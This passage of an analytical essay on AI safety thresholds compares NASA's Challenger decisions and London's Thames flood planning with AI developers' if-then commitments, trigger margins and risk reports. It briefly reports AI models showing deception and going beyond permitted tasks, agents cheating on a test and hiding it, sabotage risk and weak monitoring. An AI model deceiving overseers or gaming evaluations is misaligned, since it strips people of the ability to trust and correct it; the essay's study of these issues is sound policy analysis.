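Unlike the pilots in the survey, who knew they were breaking a rule, most of the engineers and managers who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 thought they were following their rules. The accident killed all seven crew members. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who began studying the accident because it looked like misconduct, found that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure for making decisions.

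The Challenger accident began with the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets. They were not designed to erode, but on some flights they did. Engineers studied the damage, believed they understood it and judged it acceptable. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* describes how NASA waived its requirements for the O-rings instead of stopping the programme to redesign the joint.

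Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why years of damage did not cause more alarm. A shuttle flight with erosion would be followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers that their latest fix had worked. When the damage went beyond what they had accepted, they thought the circumstances too unusual to recur. Once erosion had become common, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Vaughan calls this process the *normalisation of deviance*. People gradually come to treat departures from a standard as normal, and only outsiders, or investigators after an accident, still see them as departures.

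NASA's formal review before each flight was supposed to catch such problems. But the senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for information, and each finding that the damage was safe became part of the basis for the next, so the review itself had a rolling baseline.

Pressure to keep to the launch schedule also mattered. Although NASA halted flights for faults that could clearly destroy a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, it would not delay them for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to withstand.

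The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, described how the safety margins shrank. In an experiment, an O-ring failed only when it was cut as deep as its own radius. Erosion on an earlier flight had reached a third of that depth, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* compares this to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

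His account of the turbine blades in the main engines is an even clearer case of a threshold being moved. NASA at first seems to have required two sample engines to each run for twice the permitted time without failing. When blades began to crack, the earliest after 1,375 seconds at full power, officials set the limit for every blade at 1,375 seconds, which removed the safety factor of two. It was then argued that a crack was not a failure and that only a complete fracture should count, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

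Success encouraged all this. *Challenger*'s last flight followed 24 shuttle launches without a disaster. That record was weak evidence of safety, because even if each launch had a 1-in-25 chance of destroying the shuttle, 24 safe launches in a row would happen about 38% of the time (0.96<sup>24</sup>). Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

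Going by earlier flights, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. The engineers had proposed this threshold only hours before the launch, and they lacked the data to defend it against people who wanted to go ahead.

NASA changed a good deal afterwards. It began to record every anomaly to follow trends, and let engineers take part in the whole review. But the safety offices at its centres still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and budget decisions by the White House and Congress undid some of the other reforms. NASA had also come to accept foam breaking off the fuel tank, which had been happening for years when the agency lost the shuttle *Columbia* and another seven people in 2003.

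### If-then commitments

AI companies adopted their own fixed thresholds in 2023 through *if-then commitments*, in which a developer promises to take a certain precaution if its AI reaches a certain level of ability. For example, if a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company would have to protect the model better against misuse and theft.

Setting thresholds in advance should suit a technology whose dangers are still uncertain. People who expect a dangerous ability soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can sign the same promise, because it requires little of them unless the ability appears. In principle, the promise also lets a developer avoid both halves of Collingridge's dilemma by agreeing on the response before it has much to lose.

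Anthropic published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped the precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 and ASL-3 were fairly detailed, but the company left the higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet tell what they would need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

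Anthropic (2026) recalls hoping that a firm requirement would push its own staff to build safeguards faster, that other companies would copy the policy, and that governments might turn it into law. It also hoped that reaching a threshold would be an occasion to show others the evidence and persuade them to act. This last hope is especially relevant to a gradual path, because it was an attempt to create an alarm where the technology might not provide one.

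OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* provides a template for developers further behind. A company starts with cheap tests and sets the threshold scores well below the level of human experts. If a model exceeds those scores, the company must run more thorough tests. It must repeat these whenever it uses four times as much effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms), and at least every six months. If it cannot rule out a dangerous ability with some margin, it must act as though the model has that ability. It must also halt frontier development if it can't confirm that its security is good enough within four weeks of starting the tests.

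### Where a trigger has to sit

The margin in METR's template matters more than it may seem to. Suppose a test scores a dangerous ability on a scale where 100 is the danger line. The test's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the ability grows by 15 points between tests. A company wants to be 95% confident that a model it passes today will not have reached 100 by the next test.

A model at 85 today will get to 100 by then, so the test has to catch any model at 85 or above. If the errors follow a bell curve, a score falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below the true level only 5% of the time. The trigger must therefore be no higher than

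100 − 15 − (1.645 × 10) ≈ 69.

At 69, a model seems to be 31 points below the danger line and would take two more rounds of testing to reach it. Nobody using it would notice anything alarming. False alarms would also be common. A model with a true level of only 60 would score above the trigger about one time in five.

People could easily decide that such a trigger is far too strict and raise it to 100. They would be right that most models that set off the lower trigger were still harmless. But with the trigger at 100, a model at 90 would pass 84% of the time and reach 105 before the next test.

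The trigger can safely go higher only if the company tests more accurately or more often.

| Measurement error | Growth between tests | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 69 |
| 5 | 15 | 77 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 76 |
| 10 | 30 | 54 |

The last row shows what happens if the company waits twice as long between tests. Anthropic made a similar change in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) reports that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that it then extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. Careful tests are better than rushed ones, but in this example the error would have to fall from 10 to below 1 to make up for the longer wait.

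According to the same page, Anthropic's original policy required a buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale, but in one area the company had not designed its tests to establish that buffer, because nobody could yet predict such buffers with confidence. The company relied on rough predictions and thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

Gradual progress helps here because the calculation works only if growth between tests is predictable. A sudden jump of 40 points would take a model from 65, which is below the trigger, to well past the danger line. The example also leaves out lead time, and accounting for it would lower the trigger further.

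### When the lines came near

In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections for the models that might need them. Its main worry was that people with modest resources could use AI to help make chemical or biological weapons. The protections included software that screens users' requests and the model's answers.

Anthropic was not sure that its models had crossed the threshold. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. The company calls this the "zone of ambiguity", and it put the protections in place anyway.

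Anthropic treated doubt as a reason to act, which is how a trigger is supposed to work. It helped that Anthropic could add the safeguards on its own, at what it considers a reasonable cost. That month it also narrowed the security standard slightly, in a revision it described as minor. A revised footnote excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders, where the earlier version had excluded insiders only if they were highly sophisticated and working for a state.

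The ambiguity was a bigger obstacle to persuading others than to acting alone. A company that is unsure whether it has reached a threshold can still take precautions, but it has a weak case for asking its competitors to do the same.

Gradual progress makes this worse. In the example above, if a model scored between about 84 and 116, people couldn't say with 95% confidence whether its true score was above or below 100. A model that gained 15 points per test would get through that range in about two rounds, and a jump of 50 points could skip it. A model that gained 5 points per test would take six or seven rounds, and in each of them someone could argue in good faith for waiting. So although a slow path gives people more time to act on a trigger, it also gives them more chances to dispute it.

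By early 2026 Anthropic was having the same trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. On February 10 it determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

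Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It dropped its pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company said it rewrote the policy because the thresholds were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and it might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. For instance, the research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

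Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the precautions that the company plans to take whatever other companies do from more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic defends the split by arguing that the danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others with weaker protections carried on, it argues, those others would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has added some commitments that apply when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

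The argument is reasonable within limits, and it describes the same problem as the five developers turning one dial. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. Anthropic also counts as a success the pressure that the old policy put on its staff, which presumably came partly from knowing that the alternative was to stop. The new goals for safety work are public, and the company promises to grade itself on them, but they are not binding.

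Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no such promise from an AI company is worth anything. In April, after readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, a freedom that every company already has and that the original promise was meant to limit.

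Anthropic announced the change, explained it and kept the old versions online, so this was not quite the normalisation of deviance seen at NASA, where people widened their limits without noticing how far they had moved. It was more like a crew openly changing its landing criteria before the descent. But the timing was awkward, because the company was already having trouble showing that it was still on the safe side of a threshold.

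OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is a better example of a company holding to a standard to its own disadvantage. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model's problems included deception and difficulty keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

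OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it had delayed its plans rather than changed course. It also had unusually strong reasons to be careful, because at the time of the decision the Senate was investigating it and it had just begun its second pause in training. Still, it gave up a planned release because of its own test results. Deception in a test may be easier to act on than a dangerous ability, because a deceptive model has already done something wrong, while a dangerous ability only might lead to harm.

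### Arguments in place of lines

Anthropic now relies less on fixed levels and more on Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report describes what the company's models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections are in place, and judges the overall risk. A written argument can include evidence that a single score would miss. But the people writing it can also convince themselves too easily, as happened in NASA's flight reviews, so it matters a good deal who checks it.

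In October 2026 METR published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mostly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

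If METR is right, these models will not stay safe as they improve. METR described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic may have assessed the risk correctly, but METR was not confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. The public report would therefore have reassured readers too much, even though its conclusion was probably right. NASA's outside safety panel was also independent, but it inspected only occasionally and rarely heard about problems that engineers did not already consider serious. METR had better access, though Anthropic still decided what the public could see.

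### Automated AI research as a hard case

A threshold for AI that automates AI research would be especially valuable, because progress toward all the other thresholds could speed up sharply once it is crossed. It is also unusually hard to define. A test for help with weapons can at least compare what people achieve with and without a model, but AI takes over the many parts of research one at a time, and only the companies doing the research can see most of it.

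Under Anthropic's current policy, the threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of progress doubles, as described earlier, and AI's own work is a plausible cause.

It makes a large difference whether the threshold is double the pace of progress or double the productivity of researchers. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If AI instead helped researchers make two years' worth of algorithmic improvements in one, while computing power grew as usual, the gain would be 3 × 9 = 27, equal to only a year and a half of normal progress. A company could therefore double what its researchers achieve and still be well short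 of the threshold. In February, some readers could have taken the policy to mean doubled productivity, but Anthropic made clear in April that it did not.

Anthropic was probably near the threshold by November, as the earlier comparison of baselines described. Under the 2026 policy, crossing it does not require a halt. Anthropic plans to log all its important development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour, to run ambitious security projects, and to let at least one outside expert review its Risk Reports. Some of this was under way before the company neared the threshold. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security strong enough to resist most state hackers and controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass.

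Google DeepMind's public statements show how differently people can interpret the same situation. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported no significant speed-up in its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes, and an internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company attributed this to more computing power and investment.

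At the end of November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind. He said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The two statements may reflect loose wording or a real change over a few weeks, but they could also both be true. If research gets harder as a field matures, AI might be doing a lot of work just to keep progress at its old pace. A company would then be nearing a threshold based on how much of the work people still do, but not one based on acceleration. If it had not chosen between the two beforehand, it could pick whichever suited it.

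Milestones that sounded decisive in advance can also pass without any response. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One researcher, at a leading AI company, was watching for models that could do 40-hour tasks and guessed that this might take another five doublings in task length. About a year later, the best models were handling tasks of roughly a working week. Nobody had promised to do anything when that happened, so it was treated as just another data point.

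### The dispute over red lines

Twenty of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems to themselves. But the interviewees were split on whether to set red lines, which Field and colleagues defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if AI crosses them.

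Part of the difficulty is that a line has to be specific to be enforceable, but as one forecaster put it, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. A score on a programming test is easy to check, but it may have little to do with whether AI can improve itself without human help. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the worry well, but no inspector could measure it, and a loose reading could include ordinary software tools, which already help build better software.

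Thresholds are also hard to time. A researcher who had worked at a leading company said that a threshold set too early could hold back useful work, while one set too late would be useless. Another thought that any fixed threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it and turn out to be harmless. Several interviewees also doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or enforce it without intrusive surveillance.

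The trigger calculation addresses some of this. A threshold low enough to be useful will usually look silly when a model first reaches it, because it has to go off while the model is still harmless. That is a good reason not to ban further progress at that point, but a weak reason not to require stricter testing. One interviewee called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is roughly the argument for automatic warnings in a cockpit.

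Many of the sceptics preferred transparency, such as a duty to report how much of a company's research is now done by AI. Almost all the interviewees favoured something of this kind. It would give governments information they lack, and it works even if nobody knows yet where the danger begins. But it would not commit anyone to act on that information. NASA's staff all knew about the O-ring erosion and its history, and they still launched Challenger.

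The interviews are a better guide to the arguments than to how many researchers hold them, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the selection was not random. A larger study, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern when it put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024. Its researchers came from several institutions, including Oxford and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

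The experts broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They worried that companies would, deliberately or not, underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. Most also agreed that a company that crosses a threshold should say so publicly and tell the main people affected. They did not agree on what else it should do.

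Support is therefore stronger for setting thresholds than for carrying out the responses they are meant to trigger. This gap is serious because Anthropic's experience suggests that companies accept a threshold until the response becomes expensive. The survey may also overstate support for thresholds, since it included no direct question about whether they were a good idea.

### What the law adds

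California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The state can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, explains the reasoning behind the law. Legislating too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check their claims. This evidence is meant to lead to better laws later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

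This makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore its framework the way pilots ignore the go-around rule. It does much less to stop a company from rewriting the framework, because the law sets no level of ability at which a developer must stop. A $1 million fine is small for companies that spend billions on computing power, so the fear of public exposure may matter more.

The legal duty does not automatically cover everything a company has promised. Anthropic, for example, meets SB 53's requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a first step. They want California to build up its ability to evaluate AI, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates its own development.

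## Choosing decision points by how long a response takes

A trigger can come too late even if it allows for every error in a test, because the response may take years. A flood barrier across a large river, for example, can take decades to plan, approve and build. Some flood engineers now work backwards from the date when a new defence must be in operation to the date when somebody has to choose it.

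### Watching a plan's assumptions

In 1993, James Dewar and colleagues at the research organisation RAND set out assumption-based planning, a forerunner of these methods. Planners list the assumptions an existing plan depends on and look for those that could fail while the plan is in use. For each of these, they choose a *signpost*, something they can track to see whether the assumption still holds.

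For example, an AI developer that monitors its models' chain of thought assumes that a model has to write out its reasoning to do anything dangerous. A sensible signpost would be the hardest task that models can complete without writing out their reasoning.

A signpost alone doesn't commit anyone to act, so later methods add a trigger and a prepared response. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes several kinds of response. A defensive action protects the plan without changing it, and a corrective action adjusts it. Planners reassess the whole plan if the assumptions critical to its success have clearly failed, and this response is the most likely to lead to a course change.

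### Policies with a sell-by date

Haasnoot and colleagues combine signposts with a method for finding how long each policy will last. Planners first set measurable objectives. They then test each possible policy against many scenarios to find its *adaptation tipping point*, the conditions under which it stops meeting those objectives. The date when those conditions arrive is the policy's sell-by date.

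The tipping point can be well known even if the date is not. A sea wall built for half a metre of sea-level rise stops being adequate at that level, whether the sea reaches it in 2060 or 2100. A rough range, such as 40 to 60 years with an average of 50, is enough for planning.

Planners next draw a map of the alternatives, laid out like a metro map with time running from left to right. Each line is a policy and ends where that policy stops working. Stations show where planners can change to another policy. In the paper's example, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. Policies A and D would then work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Policy B would last only about five years, and C would last the century unless one scenario came true. Planners who choose C take a risk, but they can see in advance which policies they could still switch to if it failed.

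Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry summers. They estimated that current policy would be adequate for about 30 years and that modest improvements would add about ten more. As the sea rises, the Dutch could let the lake rise too, so that it still drains by gravity, or use very large pumps to hold it at its present level. The pumps would protect against floods, but committing to a fixed level would rule out raising the lake to store more water for droughts. Planners can use this kind of map to spot such side effects before they build the pumps.

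Planners then pick a few preferred routes, choose what to monitor, and set triggers for switching between them. The final plan separates what they must do now from what can wait, and includes cheap steps that keep later choices open. Since the next policy has to be working when the old one reaches its tipping point, the trigger must come earlier than that point by at least the next policy's lead time.

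### The Thames plan

London has used a plan of this kind, Thames Estuary 2100, since 2012. England's Environment Agency runs the plan, which covers the Thames Barrier and the walls along the river. The barrier is a row of ten steel gates that closes the river to storm surges from the North Sea. Together, the barrier and walls protect about 1.4 million people.

The Environment Agency checks ten indicators of change every five years, including the number of people at risk and the condition of the defences, and revises the plan every ten years. The first indicator is sea level, which helps planners judge when to raise walls and when to build a major new defence, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016).

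The limit that matters most for the walls is how often the barrier can close each year. As the sea rises, operators have to close it more often, which leaves less time for maintenance. In *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, Brand and Haigh put the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. Higher walls upstream would let operators leave the gates open on more high tides, so the walls have to be raised before closures reach that number.

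PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that the barrier's builders expected it to close two or three times a year, but it has averaged six or seven closures a year since the mid-2000s.

The first ten-year review came out in 2021. It found that sea-level rise had accelerated, defences were deteriorating faster, and the agency needed to understand barrier closures better, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* (2021). Hatchwell (2021), in a local newsletter, reports that the review put sea-level rise at 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, compared with an older trend of 1.4, and projected a rise of 1.15 metres by 2100 at Southend, near the river's mouth. At 3.6 millimetres a year, the rise from 1990 to 2100 would be only about 40 centimetres. Planners therefore can't rely on the tide gauge alone, and their deadlines depend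 on projections of further acceleration.

Brand and Haigh helped fill the gap in knowledge about closures with a model that simulates future sea levels, tides, storm surges and river flows many times. Its results led the Environment Agency to bring the deadline for raising London's walls forward by 15 years. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists this and the other changes.

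| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning the downstream work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Choose the barrier's successor | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have the successor working | By 2070 | By 2070 |

Sea level was only part of the reason for these changes. The agency moved the choice of a successor ten years earlier to allow enough time for planning and approval, but kept the date when the successor has to work. In effect, it raised its estimate of the lead time from 20 years to 30, which monitoring water levels alone would not have revealed.

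Keeping the decision open had already helped by then. In 2012 the agency favoured two options, upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. When it recalculated the costs and benefits, the alternatives were much closer together, so it kept all of them under consideration, including a barrier further downstream. Committing early would have ruled out options that now look almost as good as those two.

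A more serious problem with the plan emerged in August 2026, when Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Rosanes explains in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the barrier has worn out faster because it has been used more than expected. If a replacement still takes 30 years, it would have to be chosen between 2020 and 2030. The published plan calls only for reassessing the options by 2030 and choosing one by 2040.

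The Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026), summarising the same report, adds that closures may reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the higher walls. Closures would have to increase roughly sevenfold in less than a decade, so the figure needs better support than a second-hand summary.

Money may be a problem too. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan from 2023 to 2100, including a new barrier, at about £16.2 billion, around 50% more than the 2012 estimate. But officials estimate that the new barrier alone will cost at least £20 billion, according to IET, a British engineering institution.

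The monitoring has worked. Reviews have appeared on schedule, one identified a gap in knowledge, and the resulting research moved a deadline while there was still time to meet it. A fixed plan from 2012 would still have 2065 as the date for the walls. But nobody has yet had to commit £20 billion because of a trigger, which is the step an adaptive plan makes easiest to put off. It is also hard to tell how much the method contributed, because London can't run a rival plan in parallel on the same estuary. Dewar and colleagues pointed out that without such a comparison, following a plan over time can't prove that the planning method works.

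### The trigger for something that keeps doubling

At 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea rises about 11 centimetres in 30 years, so a trigger that allows for a 30-year lead time sits only 11 centimetres below the danger level. A quantity that keeps doubling needs a much larger margin. Suppose it doubles every *D* months and a response takes *L* months. While people wait for the response, the quantity doubles *L*/*D* times. To be no higher than the dangerous level when the response takes effect, it must start from

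dangerous level × 2<sup>−*L*/*D*</sup>.

If the quantity doubles every four months and the response takes twelve months, the quantity doubles three times before the response is complete, so the trigger should be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level. The table gives the trigger as a share of that level.

| Time the response takes | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
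| 24 months | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 35% |
| 8 months | 25% | 50% |
| 4 months | 50% | 71% |
| 1 month | 84% | 92% |

At one-eighth of the dangerous level, exactly a year is left, and the response will take all of it. Most people would say at that point that there was still a long way to go.

*L* has to include the time it takes to notice the trigger and agree on a response, as well as the time it takes to carry the response out. If someone measures the quantity only every six months, it may pass the trigger almost six months before anybody knows. If people then argue for another six months about what to do, a 12-month response becomes a 24-month one, and the trigger drops from one-eighth to one-sixty-fourth. Agreeing on the response in advance removes the delay caused by arguing.

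The rule is also sensitive to the doubling time. If people set the trigger at one-eighth of the dangerous level because they expect the quantity to double every four months, but it doubles every three, it will double four times during a twelve-month response instead of three times. It will then be at twice the dangerous level when the response arrives. A further margin is needed for any error in measuring the quantity.

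Suppose, purely for illustration, that serious danger begins when METR's 50% time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, and that the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. A one-year response would have to start when the horizon reaches about 200 hours. A two-year response would have to start at about 20 hours, which the best models had already passed by the autumn of 2026, when their horizon was about a working week. On these assumptions, it is already too late for the two-year response, but people could still wait about eight months before starting the one-year response.

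### Preparing before deciding

A government can do some of the work of a response before it knows whether the response will be needed. Suppose the first eight of the twelve months go to hiring experts, drafting rules and setting up secure ways to share information, and the last four to carrying out the decision. A government that does the first eight months' work early can move its trigger from one-eighth of the dangerous level to one-half. It can then collect evidence for eight more months before acting, and will be less likely to restrict something harmless.

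This is the main idea of *Radical Optionality*, in which Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid regulating AI heavily for now but quickly build their ability to regulate it well. The final version, dated April 2026, has four assumptions.

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could really arrive within ten years.
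2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology that powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock included a fifth assumption in an earlier preview: that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks. They were right to drop it, because their argument doesn't need it. Someone who expects AI to do more harm than good has at least as much reason to want a government that can respond quickly.

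Most of the recommended powers concern information. Companies would publish less sensitive details and report sensitive ones, such as internal safety test results, confidentially to a federal agency. Auditors would check whether a company's safety policy was adequate and whether the company followed it. Employees could warn the government of a serious danger without fear of retaliation, even if their employer had broken no law. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks.

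Winter and Bullock also want to build capacity directly. They propose that the United States give its AI testing centre, CAISI, a firm legal basis and more money, since its British counterpart receives about ten times as much. Governments would set voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft, pay experts better and perhaps keep a reserve of private specialists for emergencies. Congress would not block state AI laws until it had decided what should replace them.

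They want regulators, not legislators, to define which models a law covers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading model. A regulator could have updated the definition quickly, but the legislature would have had to pass a new bill.

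### What preparation costs

Winter and Bullock say these measures would put only a negligible burden on AI companies, because taxpayers would bear most of the cost. That is a fair description of their best example, a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration. They estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months, and no AI company covered by the rule objected to the basic idea. The claim is optimistic for the whole programme, because audits would take more work and, as Winter and Bullock concede, badly designed reporting rules could become a burden.

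Their argument about public money is weaker. They would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, they argue, the other 5% would justify the cost a thousand times over. That depends on how much the measure achieves when it works. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 5% chance of working, and that if it works, it lowers the probability of a $100 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points. Its expected benefit is

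0.05 × 0.001 × $100 trillion = $5 billion.

That is an excellent return, but it is five times the cost, not a thousand times. Political capital is also scarce even when the stakes are high, and a legislature that spends a session on reporting rules has less time for other issues.

Some libertarians object that a government with a new tool will start to imagine problems to use it on. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, admits that he can't promise this won't happen. He thinks companies may still gain, because a prepared government is more likely to respond with competent, narrow regulation if the public suddenly demands it.

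### Having an option and using it

Winter and Bullock accept that much of this capacity will have been unnecessary if AI progress stalls. It would be much worse if the danger arrived and the capacity went unused. One reader of Bullock's article commented that deciding when to use the capacity to act is a separate decision from building it, and a harder one.

The recommended powers would keep the government well informed, so it could recognise a danger sooner and design a better response. To restrict anything, however, it would usually still need new legal authority, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers, which could bypass Congress, because a government could abuse them. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American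 company over a contract negotiation. The risk of abuse is a serious reason for caution, but without emergency powers, getting legal authority would remain the slowest part of the response and take almost as long as before.

A conditional law, passed in advance, could avoid both problems. Legislators would debate its limits in calm conditions, and it would take effect only once its trigger was met. Winter and Bullock mention such rules as one way to keep regulation flexible. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes them for government bodies that use AI. For example, a pattern of incidents would automatically trigger tighter access to a system, independent review or suspension of its use. The framework is untested, and the survey evidence on thresholds suggests that agreeing on the automatic response would be the hard part.

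Capacity can also disappear. Officials abandoned the Biden administration's reporting rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. If each new administration can cancel an option, people can't count on having it when they need it.

Waiting also benefits the leading companies, because the economy comes to depend more on their systems while a government prepares. That dependence can lengthen the response that the preparation was supposed to shorten. Suppose a prepared government needs four months to act and the danger is 16 months away, so it plans to decide in month twelve. If growing dependence adds half a month to the response for every month of waiting, then by month eight the response will take eight months, which is all the time left. The government has to decide then, four months earlier than it had planned.

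Winter and Bullock argue that people who want strict rules now should support preparation in the meantime, because measures such as an international ban on frontier development had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That is reasonable if preparation and stricter rules do not compete for the same political effort. But a company that would rather avoid limits has good reason to support more reporting instead. The industry's lack of objection to the reporting rule therefore shows that the rule was easy to comply with, and perhaps also that it would have constrained the companies very little.

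### Why AI is harder to plan for than the sea

AI progress has no agreed measure comparable to a tide gauge on the Thames, whose reading in millimetres everyone can accept. With a doubling every four months, the 33-fold gap between projections from METR's data and OpenAI's internal figure amounts to a disagreement of about 20 months over when to act.

The danger level is also uncertain. Engineers know how high a river wall is, but nobody knows at what level of ability AI becomes uncontrollable, so the lead-time rule yields a fraction of an unknown number. A government can still use the rule to work out how much earlier to act if its response takes longer, but not whether the time to act has come.

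Unlike the sea, AI companies and their systems can react to being measured. A company that would face restrictions at a certain score has a reason to choose easier tests or to stop just below the line. AI systems may also interfere with the measurement, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they cheated on a test and tried to hide it. Signposts for AI therefore need safeguards against manipulation, such as outside testers and tasks that developers have not seen.

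The Thames also changes more slowly, rising by about two centimetres between five-yearly checks at its recent rate, while an AI ability that doubles every four months nearly triples between six-monthly reviews. A single agency runs the Thames plan, whereas a trigger for AI would have to work on several competing companies in more than one country.

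## Proposals to slow, cap or stop frontier AI

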